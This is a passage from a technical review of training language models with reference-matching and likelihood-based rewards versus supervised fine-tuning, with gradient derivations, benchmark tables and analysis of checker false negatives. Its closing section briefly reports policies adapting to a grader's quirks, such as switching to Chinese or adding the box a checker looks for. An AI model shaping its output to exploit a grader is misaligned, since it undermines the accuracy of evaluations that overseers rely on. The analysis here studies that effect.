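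The reference term, after the plus sign, is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the reference with the sampled reasoning placed before it. Without reasoning, only this term remains and the method is exactly SFT. The policy therefore learns the reference's wording directly from this term, as well as through the reward.

VeriFree's gradient also has a reference term, but multiplies it by the probability of the reference. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the reasoning concludes there are 7 apples but the reference says 6. The log-probability reward still trains the model to write "6" after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own conclusions. In VeriFree, the reference term has little weight in this case because "6" is improbable after that reasoning. But the probability of a 200-token reference is close to zero even after good reasoning, so the model learns almost nothing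 from it under VeriFree. The published *RLPR* update omits the reference term.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, refine the log-probability reward in a method called JEPO. It scores a group of G samples together:

log [ (π(y\*|x,z₁) + … + π(y\*|x,z_G)) / G ]

Suppose the reference has a probability of 0.5 after one piece of reasoning and 0.005 after another. The average of the two logarithms is −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05. JEPO averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm and gets −1.4, which corresponds to 0.25. JEPO's value is a better estimate of the log-probability that the policy reaches the reference with newly sampled reasoning, and one bad attempt lowers it less. Each sample's advantage is the group's score minus the score without that sample, here +3.9 and −0.7, before further rescaling.

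### Short and long answers compared

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested all these formulas except *NOVER*'s under the same conditions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two mathematics datasets with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They also used two datasets with mostly long answers, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), each with about 50,000 examples.

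The table shows the percentage of short answers that were correct when the model always chose the most probable next token. SFT here means training on the final answer without reasoning.

| Model and data | Before training | SFT | Exact-match reward | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
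| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 18.3 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 9.9 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 11.5 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

The probability-based rewards did about as well as exact matching or slightly better. But when the model sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the log-probability reward had a success rate 7 to 13 points below that of exact matching.

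Kwiatkowski and colleagues also measured perplexity. Lower is better, and a value of 2 means that the model gives reference tokens a typical probability of one half. The log-probability reward brought perplexity on the short answers down to 1.6 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 for SFT, 5.9 to 15.3 for the plain probability and 8.3 to 34.9 for exact matching. The plain probability reward is almost the same whether the model gives the right answer a 1% chance or none, whereas the log-probability reward is far lower in the second case. Models trained on log-probabilities therefore keep some probability on every plausible answer, which probably also explains why they do worse when their answers are sampled at random.

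For the long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured perplexity on references that the models hadn't trained on. The numbers in brackets are the average reasoning length in tokens, including about five formatting tokens.

| Model and data | Before training | SFT | Log-probability | JEPO | Mean token probability | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 (474) | 3.04 (5) | 3.04 (9) | 3.04 (34) | 3.05 (9) | 3.62 (470) |
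| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 (226) | 2.77 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.78 (14) | 2.78 (10) | 3.27 (225) |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 (134) | 2.56 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.59 (9) | 4.84 (59) |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 (84) | 2.44 (5) | 2.44 (17) | 2.45 (17) | 2.46 (15) | 3.66 (17) |

The plain probability didn't help on proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability reward matched SFT almost exactly, but the reasoning shrank from as many as 474 tokens to about ten, so the training was effectively SFT. The mean token probability did nearly as well, but this version included the reference term that the *RLPR* update omits, so the result may not apply to *RLPR*.

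Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. Nobody checked whether the proofs were valid or the replies to instructions were useful. Jiang and colleagues did use a judge, and in their experiments a reward of this kind performed almost as well as a reward model. Such a reward can therefore improve long answers, even if reasoning contributes little to the improvement.

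### Why the reasoning disappears

The collapse starts because, in the untrained models, longer reasoning for a given problem tends to go with a lower log-probability for the reference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this pattern by sampling 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems. Since the update compares samples for the same problem, it favors the short ones from the start. Under this reward, reasoning shrank at first on both the short-answer and long-answer datasets, but later recovered only on the short-answer ones.

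Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **A stronger penalty for leaving the starting model.** This preserved the reasoning but made the references less probable.
- **A penalty for short reasoning.** They subtracted a fixed amount for every token below a threshold, which they set between 100 and 500 tokens. The result was the same.
- **A warm start.** They first fine-tuned Llama to write proofs after reasoning that it had generated earlier. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of SFT.

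Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Long reasoning may take longer to learn, because a single reward gives little information about which of several hundred tokens helped. That would explain the dip and recovery on short answers, but not why there was no dip under the plain probability reward. If it were right, the penalty for short reasoning should also have helped, and it did not. Alternatively, a model may reason internally while it writes a long answer, but have no room to do so in a very short one. The researchers suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length.

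The way the reward is computed probably contributes too. When the policy scores the 150th token of a proof, it has already processed the first 149 reference tokens, which usually predict the next token better than the policy's own reasoning does. Because a proof is itself written-out reasoning, separate reasoning may add little.

Reference length can't fully explain the collapse, because Zhou and colleagues also saw it with references of fewer than seven tokens. When they trained on their web questions with JEPO, the reasoning almost vanished and the model ended up worse than before training. On a cleaner set of mathematics problems, JEPO worked normally and scored 83.0% on a standard test, compared with 84.6% for VeriFree. They suspect the collapse came from noisy references combined with JEPO's reference term, which has full weight however bad the reasoning is.

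Tang and colleagues report a better result for JEPO on long answers. In their experiments on proofs, it eventually gave the references a higher probability than SFT did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this took about ten times as much training, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues also used mainly larger models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Reasoning may thus help on long answers after enough training, but it takes much more compute than on short ones. This comparison, too, measured the probability of the reference proofs instead of the correctness of new ones.

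### Rewarding answers that differ from the reference

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that probability rewards make models cling to the wording of the reference. Their method adds a small bonus to the *RLPR* reward. Let r(y\*) be the mean token probability of the reference and r(y) that of the policy's own answer, both after the same reasoning. With the default settings, the reward is

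0.99 · r(y\*) + 0.01 · [r(y\*) − r(y)]

The second part counts only if the difference in brackets is positive and no larger than a tenth of r(y\*). If the reference scores 0.80, an answer that scores 0.75 gets a bonus of 0.0005, while one that scores 0.70 gets none. The idea is that if the policy assigns both answers similar probabilities after the same reasoning, they probably mean the same thing.

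Huang and colleagues trained on the same short-answer questions as *RLPR* but also tested long-form writing, which a 7-billion-parameter model graded. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.9 with *DARL* and 67.5 with *RLPR*, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.6 and 53.5. On six reasoning benchmarks, the average rose from 50.0 to 51.3 for Qwen and barely changed for Llama. When DeepSeek-V3 reworded the reference answers, the *DARL* model gave the new versions a higher probability than the *RLPR* model did.

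These gains are surprisingly large for a bonus that cannot exceed 0.001. GRPO can amplify a small difference in reward when the other rewards in a group are nearly equal, but some of the improvement may be due to chance. The average on three benchmarks did not vary smoothly with the bonus's weight. It was 59.2 without the bonus, 62.6 with a weight of 0.01, 60.2 with 0.05 and 61.3 with 0.10.

The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the two answers agree. If the reasoning leaves 150 mEq and 390 mEq about equally probable, a response with the wrong dose can receive it too.

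## Reinforcement learning against references compared with fine-tuning on them

A developer who has reference answers can train on them directly with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without sampling answers or scoring them with a comparer. Published comparisons on long answers mostly favor reinforcement learning, but several gave SFT far fewer updates or used poor references. In the fairer comparisons, SFT does at least as well as reinforcement learning with a BLEU reward, and it loses mainly to rewards that draw on knowledge from outside the references.

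### With an exact-match reward, the two nearly coincide

Suppose the reward is 1 if the policy reproduces the whole reference y\* and 0 for anything else. The expected reward J is then π(y\*|x), the probability of the reference, just as in VeriFree. Its gradient is

∇J = ∇π(y\*|x) = π(y\*|x) · ∇log π(y\*|x)

SFT raises log π(y\*|x), so its gradient is ∇log π(y\*|x). For a single prompt, the expected reinforcement learning gradient under an exact-match reward is this same gradient multiplied by π(y\*|x). If the reference has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, that factor is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and the policy would have to write more than 10¹⁹ answers, on average, to reproduce the reference once. In practice, reinforcement learning would therefore learn nothing, while SFT learns from every reference without this scaling.

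When an update combines several prompts, weighting by probability also changes its direction. If one prompt's reference has a probability of 0.5 and another's has 0.005, the exact-match reward gives the first a hundred times the weight of the second, whereas SFT weights them equally.

The identity can also be used to describe SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward and an extra weight of 1/π(y\*|x), and *GFT* (2026) derives the same result. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weaknesses to this weight because it becomes very large when the model assigns the reference a low probability.

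In SFT, the rarity of a match exactly cancels the weight, so the updates are less extreme than the weight alone suggests. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the push on each reference token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability). The push is 1 minus the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1. Unlikely tokens dominate the update, but the push never exceeds 1.

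To fix this, Wu and colleagues propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's update by the token's probability. The two pushes become about 0.01 and 0.09, so training concentrates on tokens to which the model already gives a moderate probability. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on competition-style problems. DFT had a higher average score than SFT for all five. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and 31.6% with DFT, while Llama-3.2-3B rose from 1.2% to only 3.2% with SFT and 4.7% with DFT.

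The solutions were long, but the tests checked final answers. DFT may suit mathematics because such models already have most of the knowledge they need. It looks riskier where the reference corrects a factual error in the model. If the policy favors a dose of 390 mEq of bicarbonate and the reference gives 150, DFT would give the reference dose almost no weight because the policy assigns it a low probability.

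*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) relates the two objectives through an inequality, which in its simplest form is π(y\*|x) ≥ 1 + log π(y\*|x). SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected exact-match reward. For the 200-token reference, the bound is about −43.6. Since the expected reward can't be negative, the bound is almost uninformative for long answers.

### What changes when the reward is graded

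With any other reward r, the gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)

The sum runs over answers that the policy might write, and the reference appears only inside r. If a paraphrase earns 0.6 and its group's average is lower, training reinforces the paraphrase's own wording, while answers that score below the average become less likely. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT, by contrast, as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset in which every reference token has an advantage of 1, whether it is part of the diagnosis or a filler word.

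Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own answers, while SFT trains it on text someone else wrote. In SFT, the model learns to predict each reference token from the reference tokens before it. When the finished model answers a question, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, which SFT didn't train it to do. Jiang and colleagues give this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as one reason for SFT's weaker results on new prompts. Reweighting the tokens doesn't remove the mismatch, because the model still learns to continue from the reference text.

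A pass-or-fail reward shows most clearly how much of the difference between the two methods depends on who wrote the training texts. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removes GRPO's normalization and keeps only the samples that pass. The remaining gradient has the same form as SFT's, except that the model wrote the training texts itself.

Reinforcement learning also lets any reasoning before the answer vary. This matters a great deal for short mathematics answers. In experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, SFT on the final answers alone lowered accuracy, while rewards that left the reasoning unscored more than doubled it. The benefit is smaller for long answers, because the reasoning nearly disappeared under most of the probability rewards and lowered scores under BLEU.

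The last difference is that reinforcement learning penalizes moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), so it reweights the starting model's own answers by reward instead of copying the references. As a simplified example, suppose the hepatitis question has only four possible answers, with the made-up starting probabilities and rewards below.

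| Possible answer | Reward | Starting model | Reinforcement learning optimum, β = 0.05 | SFT target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough, in the model's own words | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "The test was negative" | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Tells the patient they are infected | 0.0 | 0.39 | 0.000004 | 0 |
| The physician's exact text | 1.0 | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 |

The physician's text almost never appears, even though it has the highest reward. Its reward is only 0.2 points higher than the thorough answer's, and it would need to be about 2.1 points higher for the two to be equally common. SFT trains the model toward putting all the probability on the physician's text, but in practice it stops well short of that. Making the model more likely to write that text also makes it more likely to write similar ones, which is why SFT helps with new questions at all.

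The two objectives also use the KL divergence in opposite directions. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) explains that SFT minimizes the divergence from the reference author's distribution to the model's. This heavily penalizes the model for giving any reference a very low probability, so it has to cover everything the author might write, including habits that don't make answers better. The penalty in reinforcement learning is an average over the policy's own answers, so the policy doesn't have to cover good answers it would never write.

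### The scores side by side

Four studies each trained the same starting model both ways on long answers. A language model graded the results in all four, except for a few benchmark scores that code can check. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and model | Before training | SFT | Reference-matching reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 (BLEU) |
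| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 (BLEU) |
| Chang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 (BLEU) |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 23.8 (BLEU), 31.1 (RLVRR) |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 (BLEU), 39.8 (RLVRR) |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.98 (PrefBERT) |
| Gunjal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 20.4% | 31.7% (judge with the reference) |

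Reinforcement learning has the best score in six of the seven rows. Hardly any of these gaps measures the training method alone.

**Number of updates.** In the main experiment of Chang and colleagues, both methods made one pass through the same 5,000 prompts. With 32 answers per batch, SFT needed about 156 updates and GRPO 1,250, because GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt and each one counts toward the batch. Chang and colleagues therefore also trained SFT models for 1,250 updates.

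| Model | SFT, one pass | SFT, 1,250 updates | BLEU reward, 1,250 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

With equal updates, BLEU goes from leading SFT to trailing it on the Qwen models. On the 3B model, the longer SFT run also beat GRPO with a reward model (36.2). More SFT didn't help Llama, possibly because it had already gone through SFT on a pool that included these prompts. The comparison still isn't perfectly fair, since SFT used five times the learning rate, and Chang and colleagues doubt that a strictly fair setup exists. SFT needs less compute for the same number of updates, because it doesn't have to generate answers.

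The BLEU-trained 7B model had some advantages that the averages don't capture. Its benchmark answers were shorter than those of the one-pass SFT model (686 tokens against 947) and less repetitive. Its claims also did better when checked against web searches, and it scored higher on creative tasks (66.7 against 60.4). Chang and colleagues don't report these measurements for the longer SFT run, which might have closed some of the gaps.

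In both of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, SFT scored higher than the BLEU reward but lower than RLVRR. With ten times as many examples, SFT scored 30.5 on the 3B model and 38.5 on the 7B model, still slightly below RLVRR. The order was the same when Llama3-70B-Instruct wrote the references instead of GPT-4o-mini, with scores of 24.8 for SFT, 28.3 for SFT on ten times the data and 28.9 for RLVRR.

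RLVRR benefited from a language model that chose its keywords and wrote its style checks, while SFT treated every token alike. RLVRR's additional references explain little of its lead over SFT.

**Reference quality.** Li and colleagues' study found the largest gap between the two methods relative to the rating scale, but it provides the least evidence about reinforcement learning. SFT lowered the model's rating from 3.59 to 2.59 out of 5. Ratings fell most on questions whose references came from Reddit (3.90 to 2.19) and least on those with references from an older OpenAI model (3.75 to 3.32). Imitating a weaker writer makes a model worse, and SFT trained the model to imitate these references for three passes at ten times GRPO's learning rate.

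The formula rewards are a better comparison with SFT, because they contain no human ratings. Like SFT, they lowered the models' ratings, though by far less on the 3B model. On the 1.5B model, the drops were about the same, and SFT ended at 2.57. PrefBERT's success therefore comes more from the 19,000 rated answers it was trained on than from reinforcement learning.

The grading may also have widened the gap. The prompts for reinforcement learning asked for factual, relevant, clear, concise and complete answers, and GPT-4 graded answers on almost the same criteria. A model that has learned to write like a Reddit user will probably lose marks for organization even when its answers are correct.

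In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. The policy could therefore learn to write answers that this judge scores highly, while the SFT model learned only from the experts' answers. A policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings without any reference scored 23.9%, 3.5 points above SFT on expert answers, so some of the 11.3-point gap does not come from matching references. Grading by a second judge or by physicians would show how much of the gap reflects better answers.

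In Shi and colleagues' DPO experiment, the models that judged their own answers had already gone through SFT on DeepSeek-V3's references, so it would be a mistake to credit the final result to DPO alone.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 25.0 | 53.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 27.1 | 42.2 | 58.7 |
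| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 14.4 | 48.8 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 56.5 | 74.1 |

SFT provided between 48% and 65% of the total improvement. It also beat DPO with a reward model, applied directly to the starting model, in three of the four cases. With weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, SFT raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by 3.7 points, down from 28.9, while the DPO stage still added 15.7, down from 19.2. On Arena-Hard, SFT's gain barely changed. The AlpacaEval result fits the idea that SFT depends more than judged comparison on having a strong model write the references, but one model and two benchmarks are not enough evidence to confirm it.

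### Why a detour through a reward could help at all

Scoring answers against a reference with a simple formula adds no information beyond the reference itself, so it isn't obvious why reinforcement learning on those scores should ever beat fine-tuning on the reference. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask the same question in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* about training on preferences, where developers usually fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning. Processing the preference data can't add information to it, and neither can sampling from the model.

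They prove that under ideal conditions the detour changes nothing. The main idea fits in a few steps:

1. Let π̂ be the policy that makes the training data most probable.
2. Any policy also defines a reward, r(x,y) = log π̂(y|x). If the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy, fitting it to the data yields this reward.
3. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness has the optimum exp(r(x,y)), rescaled to sum to one. Here exp(log π̂(y|x)) is just π̂(y|x), the policy from the first step.

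They also prove a version for SFT. Some methods add the model's own samples as examples of what not to write. In the simplest such method, the extra term averages to zero, so the expected update is identical to SFT's.

Reinforcement learning often outperforms fine-tuning in practice, so some condition must not hold. After controlled experiments on summarization, Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that checking an answer is easier than writing one, so a simple rule for recognizing good answers takes less data to learn than a policy that produces them. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule. They found evidence against several other explanations, such as the idea that reinforcement learning merely keeps the model closer to its starting point, but they don't claim to have ruled these out entirely.

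Reference-matching rewards break the conditions more directly, because the comparer uses information that isn't in the references. A language model judge already has medical knowledge, and PrefBERT was trained on thousands of ratings. Even BLEU relies on the assumption that texts sharing phrases are similar in quality, which doesn't come from the references.

If outside knowledge in the reward explains reinforcement learning's lead over SFT, the lead should grow with the amount of that knowledge, and the studies roughly show this. BLEU adds the least, and SFT matched or beat it in all five comparisons once the number of updates in Chang and colleagues' study was equal. RLVRR scored 27.0 with randomly chosen keywords, close to SFT's 26.7, and 31.1 with keywords chosen by GPT-4o-mini. On HealthBench, criteria that a language model wrote without seeing any reference produced a score of 32.0%,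 about the same as a judge that had the reference. The pattern depends partly on comparing different studies, so it is suggestive at best, but it implies that developers should ask what a comparer adds before choosing reinforcement learning.

### Memorizing and forgetting

A popular view is that SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Chu and colleagues established this view in 2025 with experiments on synthetic tasks, and others then reported similar patterns in mathematics.

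Jiang and colleagues found some memorization by the SFT model on long answers. They used embeddings to measure how similar the models' answers were to the references on 1,000 prompts from the training data and 1,000 others. Similarity fell from 0.85 on the training prompts to 0.76 on the others for the SFT model, and from 0.84 to 0.78 for the RLVRR model. The SFT model also had the higher BLEU score on the training prompts, but not on the others. Its answers to prompts it had never seen were still close to the references.

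A model can learn a new task well and still forget an old ability. Jiang and colleagues' 3B model scored 66.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before training. It scored 66.1% after SFT on 10,000 examples, 60.4% after SFT on 100,000, and 67.9% after RLVRR on 10,000. They did not run RLVRR on 100,000 examples, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning would have avoided the drop to 60.4%.

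*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) summarizes research by Shenfeld and colleagues that links forgetting to how far the model moves from its initial policy, measured by KL divergence. SFT fits the model to an outside distribution, however distant. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives, so among the many policies that would solve a new task, it tends to find one close to the initial one, even without an explicit KL penalty. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) suggests that forgetting may also come from the large, unstable updates caused by training on text unlike the model's own.

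If distance is the cause, SFT on the model's own writing should cause less forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to training on a sequence of tasks. The current model answers some prompts from earlier tasks, and the method adds the answers that score well on a task reward to the SFT data. Replaying low-scoring answers instead gave worse results than using the original training data. The paper credits the benefit to using the model's own distribution, but this result suggests that the quality of the answers matters at least as much.

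The claim that reinforcement learning generalizes while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorizes has weakened. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* points out that earlier comparisons did not separate the effect of the method from differences in optimization, data quality and the strength of the starting model. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) found that SFT generalizes as well as reinforcement learning when given enough data from a suitable source. Most of this debate concerns reasoning tasks with checkable answers, so it applies to paragraph-length answers only by analogy.

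One result on long answers does support the emphasis on data. Jiang and colleagues had their RLVRR-trained model answer the 10,000 prompts, then fine-tuned the base model on those answers with SFT. The fine-tuned model scored 29.2, compared with 26.7 for SFT on GPT-4o-mini's references and 25.0 for SFT on answers from the SFT-trained model. Fine-tuning on RLVRR's answers therefore gave the base model more than half of RLVRR's 4.4-point lead without putting it through reinforcement learning. These answers may have worked better because they were closer to what the base model would write, or because they focused on the content that the reward identified as important.

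### Methods that combine the two

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when every sample fails, and direct imitation can fail because the reference is too unlike the model's own reasoning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, address both problems with a preparatory stage before reinforcement learning:

1. The model attempts each problem 16 times. Problems it solves less than 25% of the time count as hard.
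2. For the hard problems, the model receives part of a human-written solution as a hint and writes its own solution from the beginning.
3. SFT trains the model on these guided solutions together with correct ones that it found unaided.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a check of the final answer as the reward.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. The prepared model learned faster and scored higher on three competition benchmarks than one that went straight to reinforcement learning. Preparing the model only on solutions it wrote without hints sped up early learning but led to a lower final score, so the hints contributed something the model couldn't find by itself. Direct SFT on the human solutions did much worse, both before and after reinforcement learning. The training solutions are long, but the reward and the tests depend on short final answers,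 which can also be used to filter out bad guided answers. A paragraph of medical advice can't be checked this way.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reference during reinforcement learning. It divides an expert's solution into steps and rewards the model at each step for how closely its action resembles the expert's, without scoring the reasoning before the action. The model can therefore earn partial credit on a problem it never solves, but a valid step the expert didn't take earns less.

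Other hybrids use no reward. In the self-distillation method in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, a copy of the model sees the reference and acts as the teacher. The student answers without seeing the reference and is then corrected using the teacher's probabilities. *Finetuning with Sampling* leaves SFT unchanged and uses sampling to turn the reference data into text closer to the model's own. Both methods aim to keep the content of the references while reducing how much the model has to change.

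Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT implicitly learns a reward for every token. They recover this reward from the fine-tuned model and use it for further reinforcement learning, which consistently improved on the SFT models in tests of instruction following. The recovered reward measures each token relative to a baseline, which changes the optimum and may explain the gain. By Swamy and colleagues' argument, using the SFT model's log-probabilities themselves as the reward should only return the same model.

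Running SFT before RL isn't always a good idea. Chang and colleagues needed it for Llama-3.1-8B, which could barely hold a conversation without it, but with the Qwen models, SFT followed by GRPO gave worse results than GRPO alone.

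## Correct answers that are penalised for differing from the reference

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, a reference-matching reward can in principle give full marks to any good answer, but many correct answers score low because they are worded differently from the reference, include other details or reach another valid conclusion. Most measurements of this problem use short answers, where common rule-based checkers reject between 5% and 65% of correct ones. Fixing these errors has usually improved the trained model by only two to four points. The effect on long answers is less clear, and a better comparison method can't fix every kind of difference that matters there.

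### Six kinds of difference

| Difference from the reference | Example | Comparers likely to penalize it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | "Varicella" for "chickenpox" | BLEU, ROUGE, keyword matching, probability of the reference text |
| Notation or language | 45° for π/4, or a reply in Spanish | Rule-based checkers, word matching |
| Order | The reason before the advice | ROUGE-L, RLVRR's keyword lists |
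| Level of detail | One sentence for a paragraph | BLEU's length penalty, BERTScore recall, checklists |
| Another valid conclusion | Ibuprofen for an adult's headache, where the reference gives paracetamol | Nearly all, including language model judges |
| Another valid method | A proof by induction for a geometric one | Whole-text formulas, probability rewards, rewards for matching an expert's steps |

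A capable language model judge can usually ignore differences in wording, notation and order. Differences in level of detail are harder to judge, because the right amount depends on who is asking.

Even a good judge may penalise a correct answer whose conclusion differs from the reference. If the reference mentions only paracetamol, the judge must use its own medical knowledge to accept ibuprofen, but the RefEval prompt from Shi and colleagues, for example, presents the reference as factually correct. Probability rewards can also penalise ibuprofen, because reasoning that leads to it makes the word "paracetamol" less probable.

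Most mathematics training checks only the final answer, so a model isn't penalised for using a different method from the reference. A long proof or a medical explanation has no single final answer to check, so a grader that compares the whole text with the reference may penalise a valid argument that the reference doesn't use.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on several models' answers to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the reference, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators (0.93, corrected for chance). They also tested the checkers on General-Reasoner's questions, listed below as general science. The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that each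 checker accepted, for answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Checker | Mathematics, average of four sets | General science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 |

When these checkers accepted an answer, it was correct at least 98% of the time, so nearly all their errors were false negatives. One rejected answer was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is equivalent to the reference answer, "n choose 4". The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex questions that only those models can solve.

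Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, generated four answers to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems. A checker called Prime Verifier marked 226,000 of the properly formatted answers wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual check of 200 confirmed all but one.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't the false-negative rate. The experiment used about a million answers. If the checker correctly accepted most of the others, it wrongly rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results for mathematics. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

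Small details of a checker's setup can greatly affect how many correct answers it rejects. *Where the Verifier Fails*, a September 2026 audit, tested four checker configurations on tens of thousands of rewritten answers that were certain to be equivalent to the originals. The configurations accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of them. The two lowest rates are for different settings of the same program, Math-Verify, and most of their failures came from whitespace and punctuation. A simple string comparison had the highest rate, but the audit scored each checker only on the rewrites it was supposed to handle, so string comparison doesn't necessarily recognize the most kinds of equivalence. The rewrites were also artificial, and a policy may rarely produce the ones that caused failures.

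Language model verifiers also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one rejected 16.2% of correct answers on a standard mathematics test, while a rule-based checker rejected 10.4%. The language model also accepted a third of the wrong answers, and the rule-based checker accepted none.

All these rates concern short final answers. Long answers are rarely just right or wrong, so researchers have measured related errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which a weak judge wrongly marked 6.8% of criteria as unmet, with a panel of stronger models as the standard. The rate was 4.4% for science answers. These figures cover only mistakes in applying the criteria, so they leave out correct points that earn nothing because no criterion covers them.

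Ranking errors also suggest that reference matching penalises correct answers. When Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with users' votes, it scored the preferred answer lower in about a quarter of pairs, even with five references. Some of those pairs probably contained two acceptable answers, and users may sometimes have preferred the worse one.

### Why biased rejection narrows the policy

Suppose the correct answers to a prompt come in two styles, thorough and concise, which start out equally common. The comparer gives thorough answers an average reward of 1.0 and concise ones 0.4. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a thorough answer over a concise one by exp(0.6/0.2), or e³. Thorough answers become about 20 times as common as concise ones, although both are correct.

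A checker that rejects 30% of correct answers at random, regardless of style, doesn't have this effect, because both styles earn 0.7 on average and remain equally common. The table extends the example to a policy that starts with half its answers wrong. Wrong answers always earn 0, and the random and biased checkers both reject 30% of the correct answers that the starting policy writes.

| | Wrong | Thorough and correct | Concise and correct |
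| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Optimum with a perfect checker | 0.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Optimum if the checker rejects 30% of correct answers at random | 2.9% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Optimum if the checker rejects 60% of concise answers only | 1.3% | 94.0% | 4.7% |

The biased checker leads to fewer wrong answers than the random one because the policy can switch to a style that always earns full marks. An accuracy test would therefore favor the biased checker and would not show that concise answers had almost disappeared. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy would give more than 3 million thorough answers for every concise one.

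Policies do adapt in this way. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which one policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English, and another learned to add the answer box that Math-Verify looks for. The box is harmless, but a policy that always writes thorough answers will serve some patients worse than one that can also be brief.

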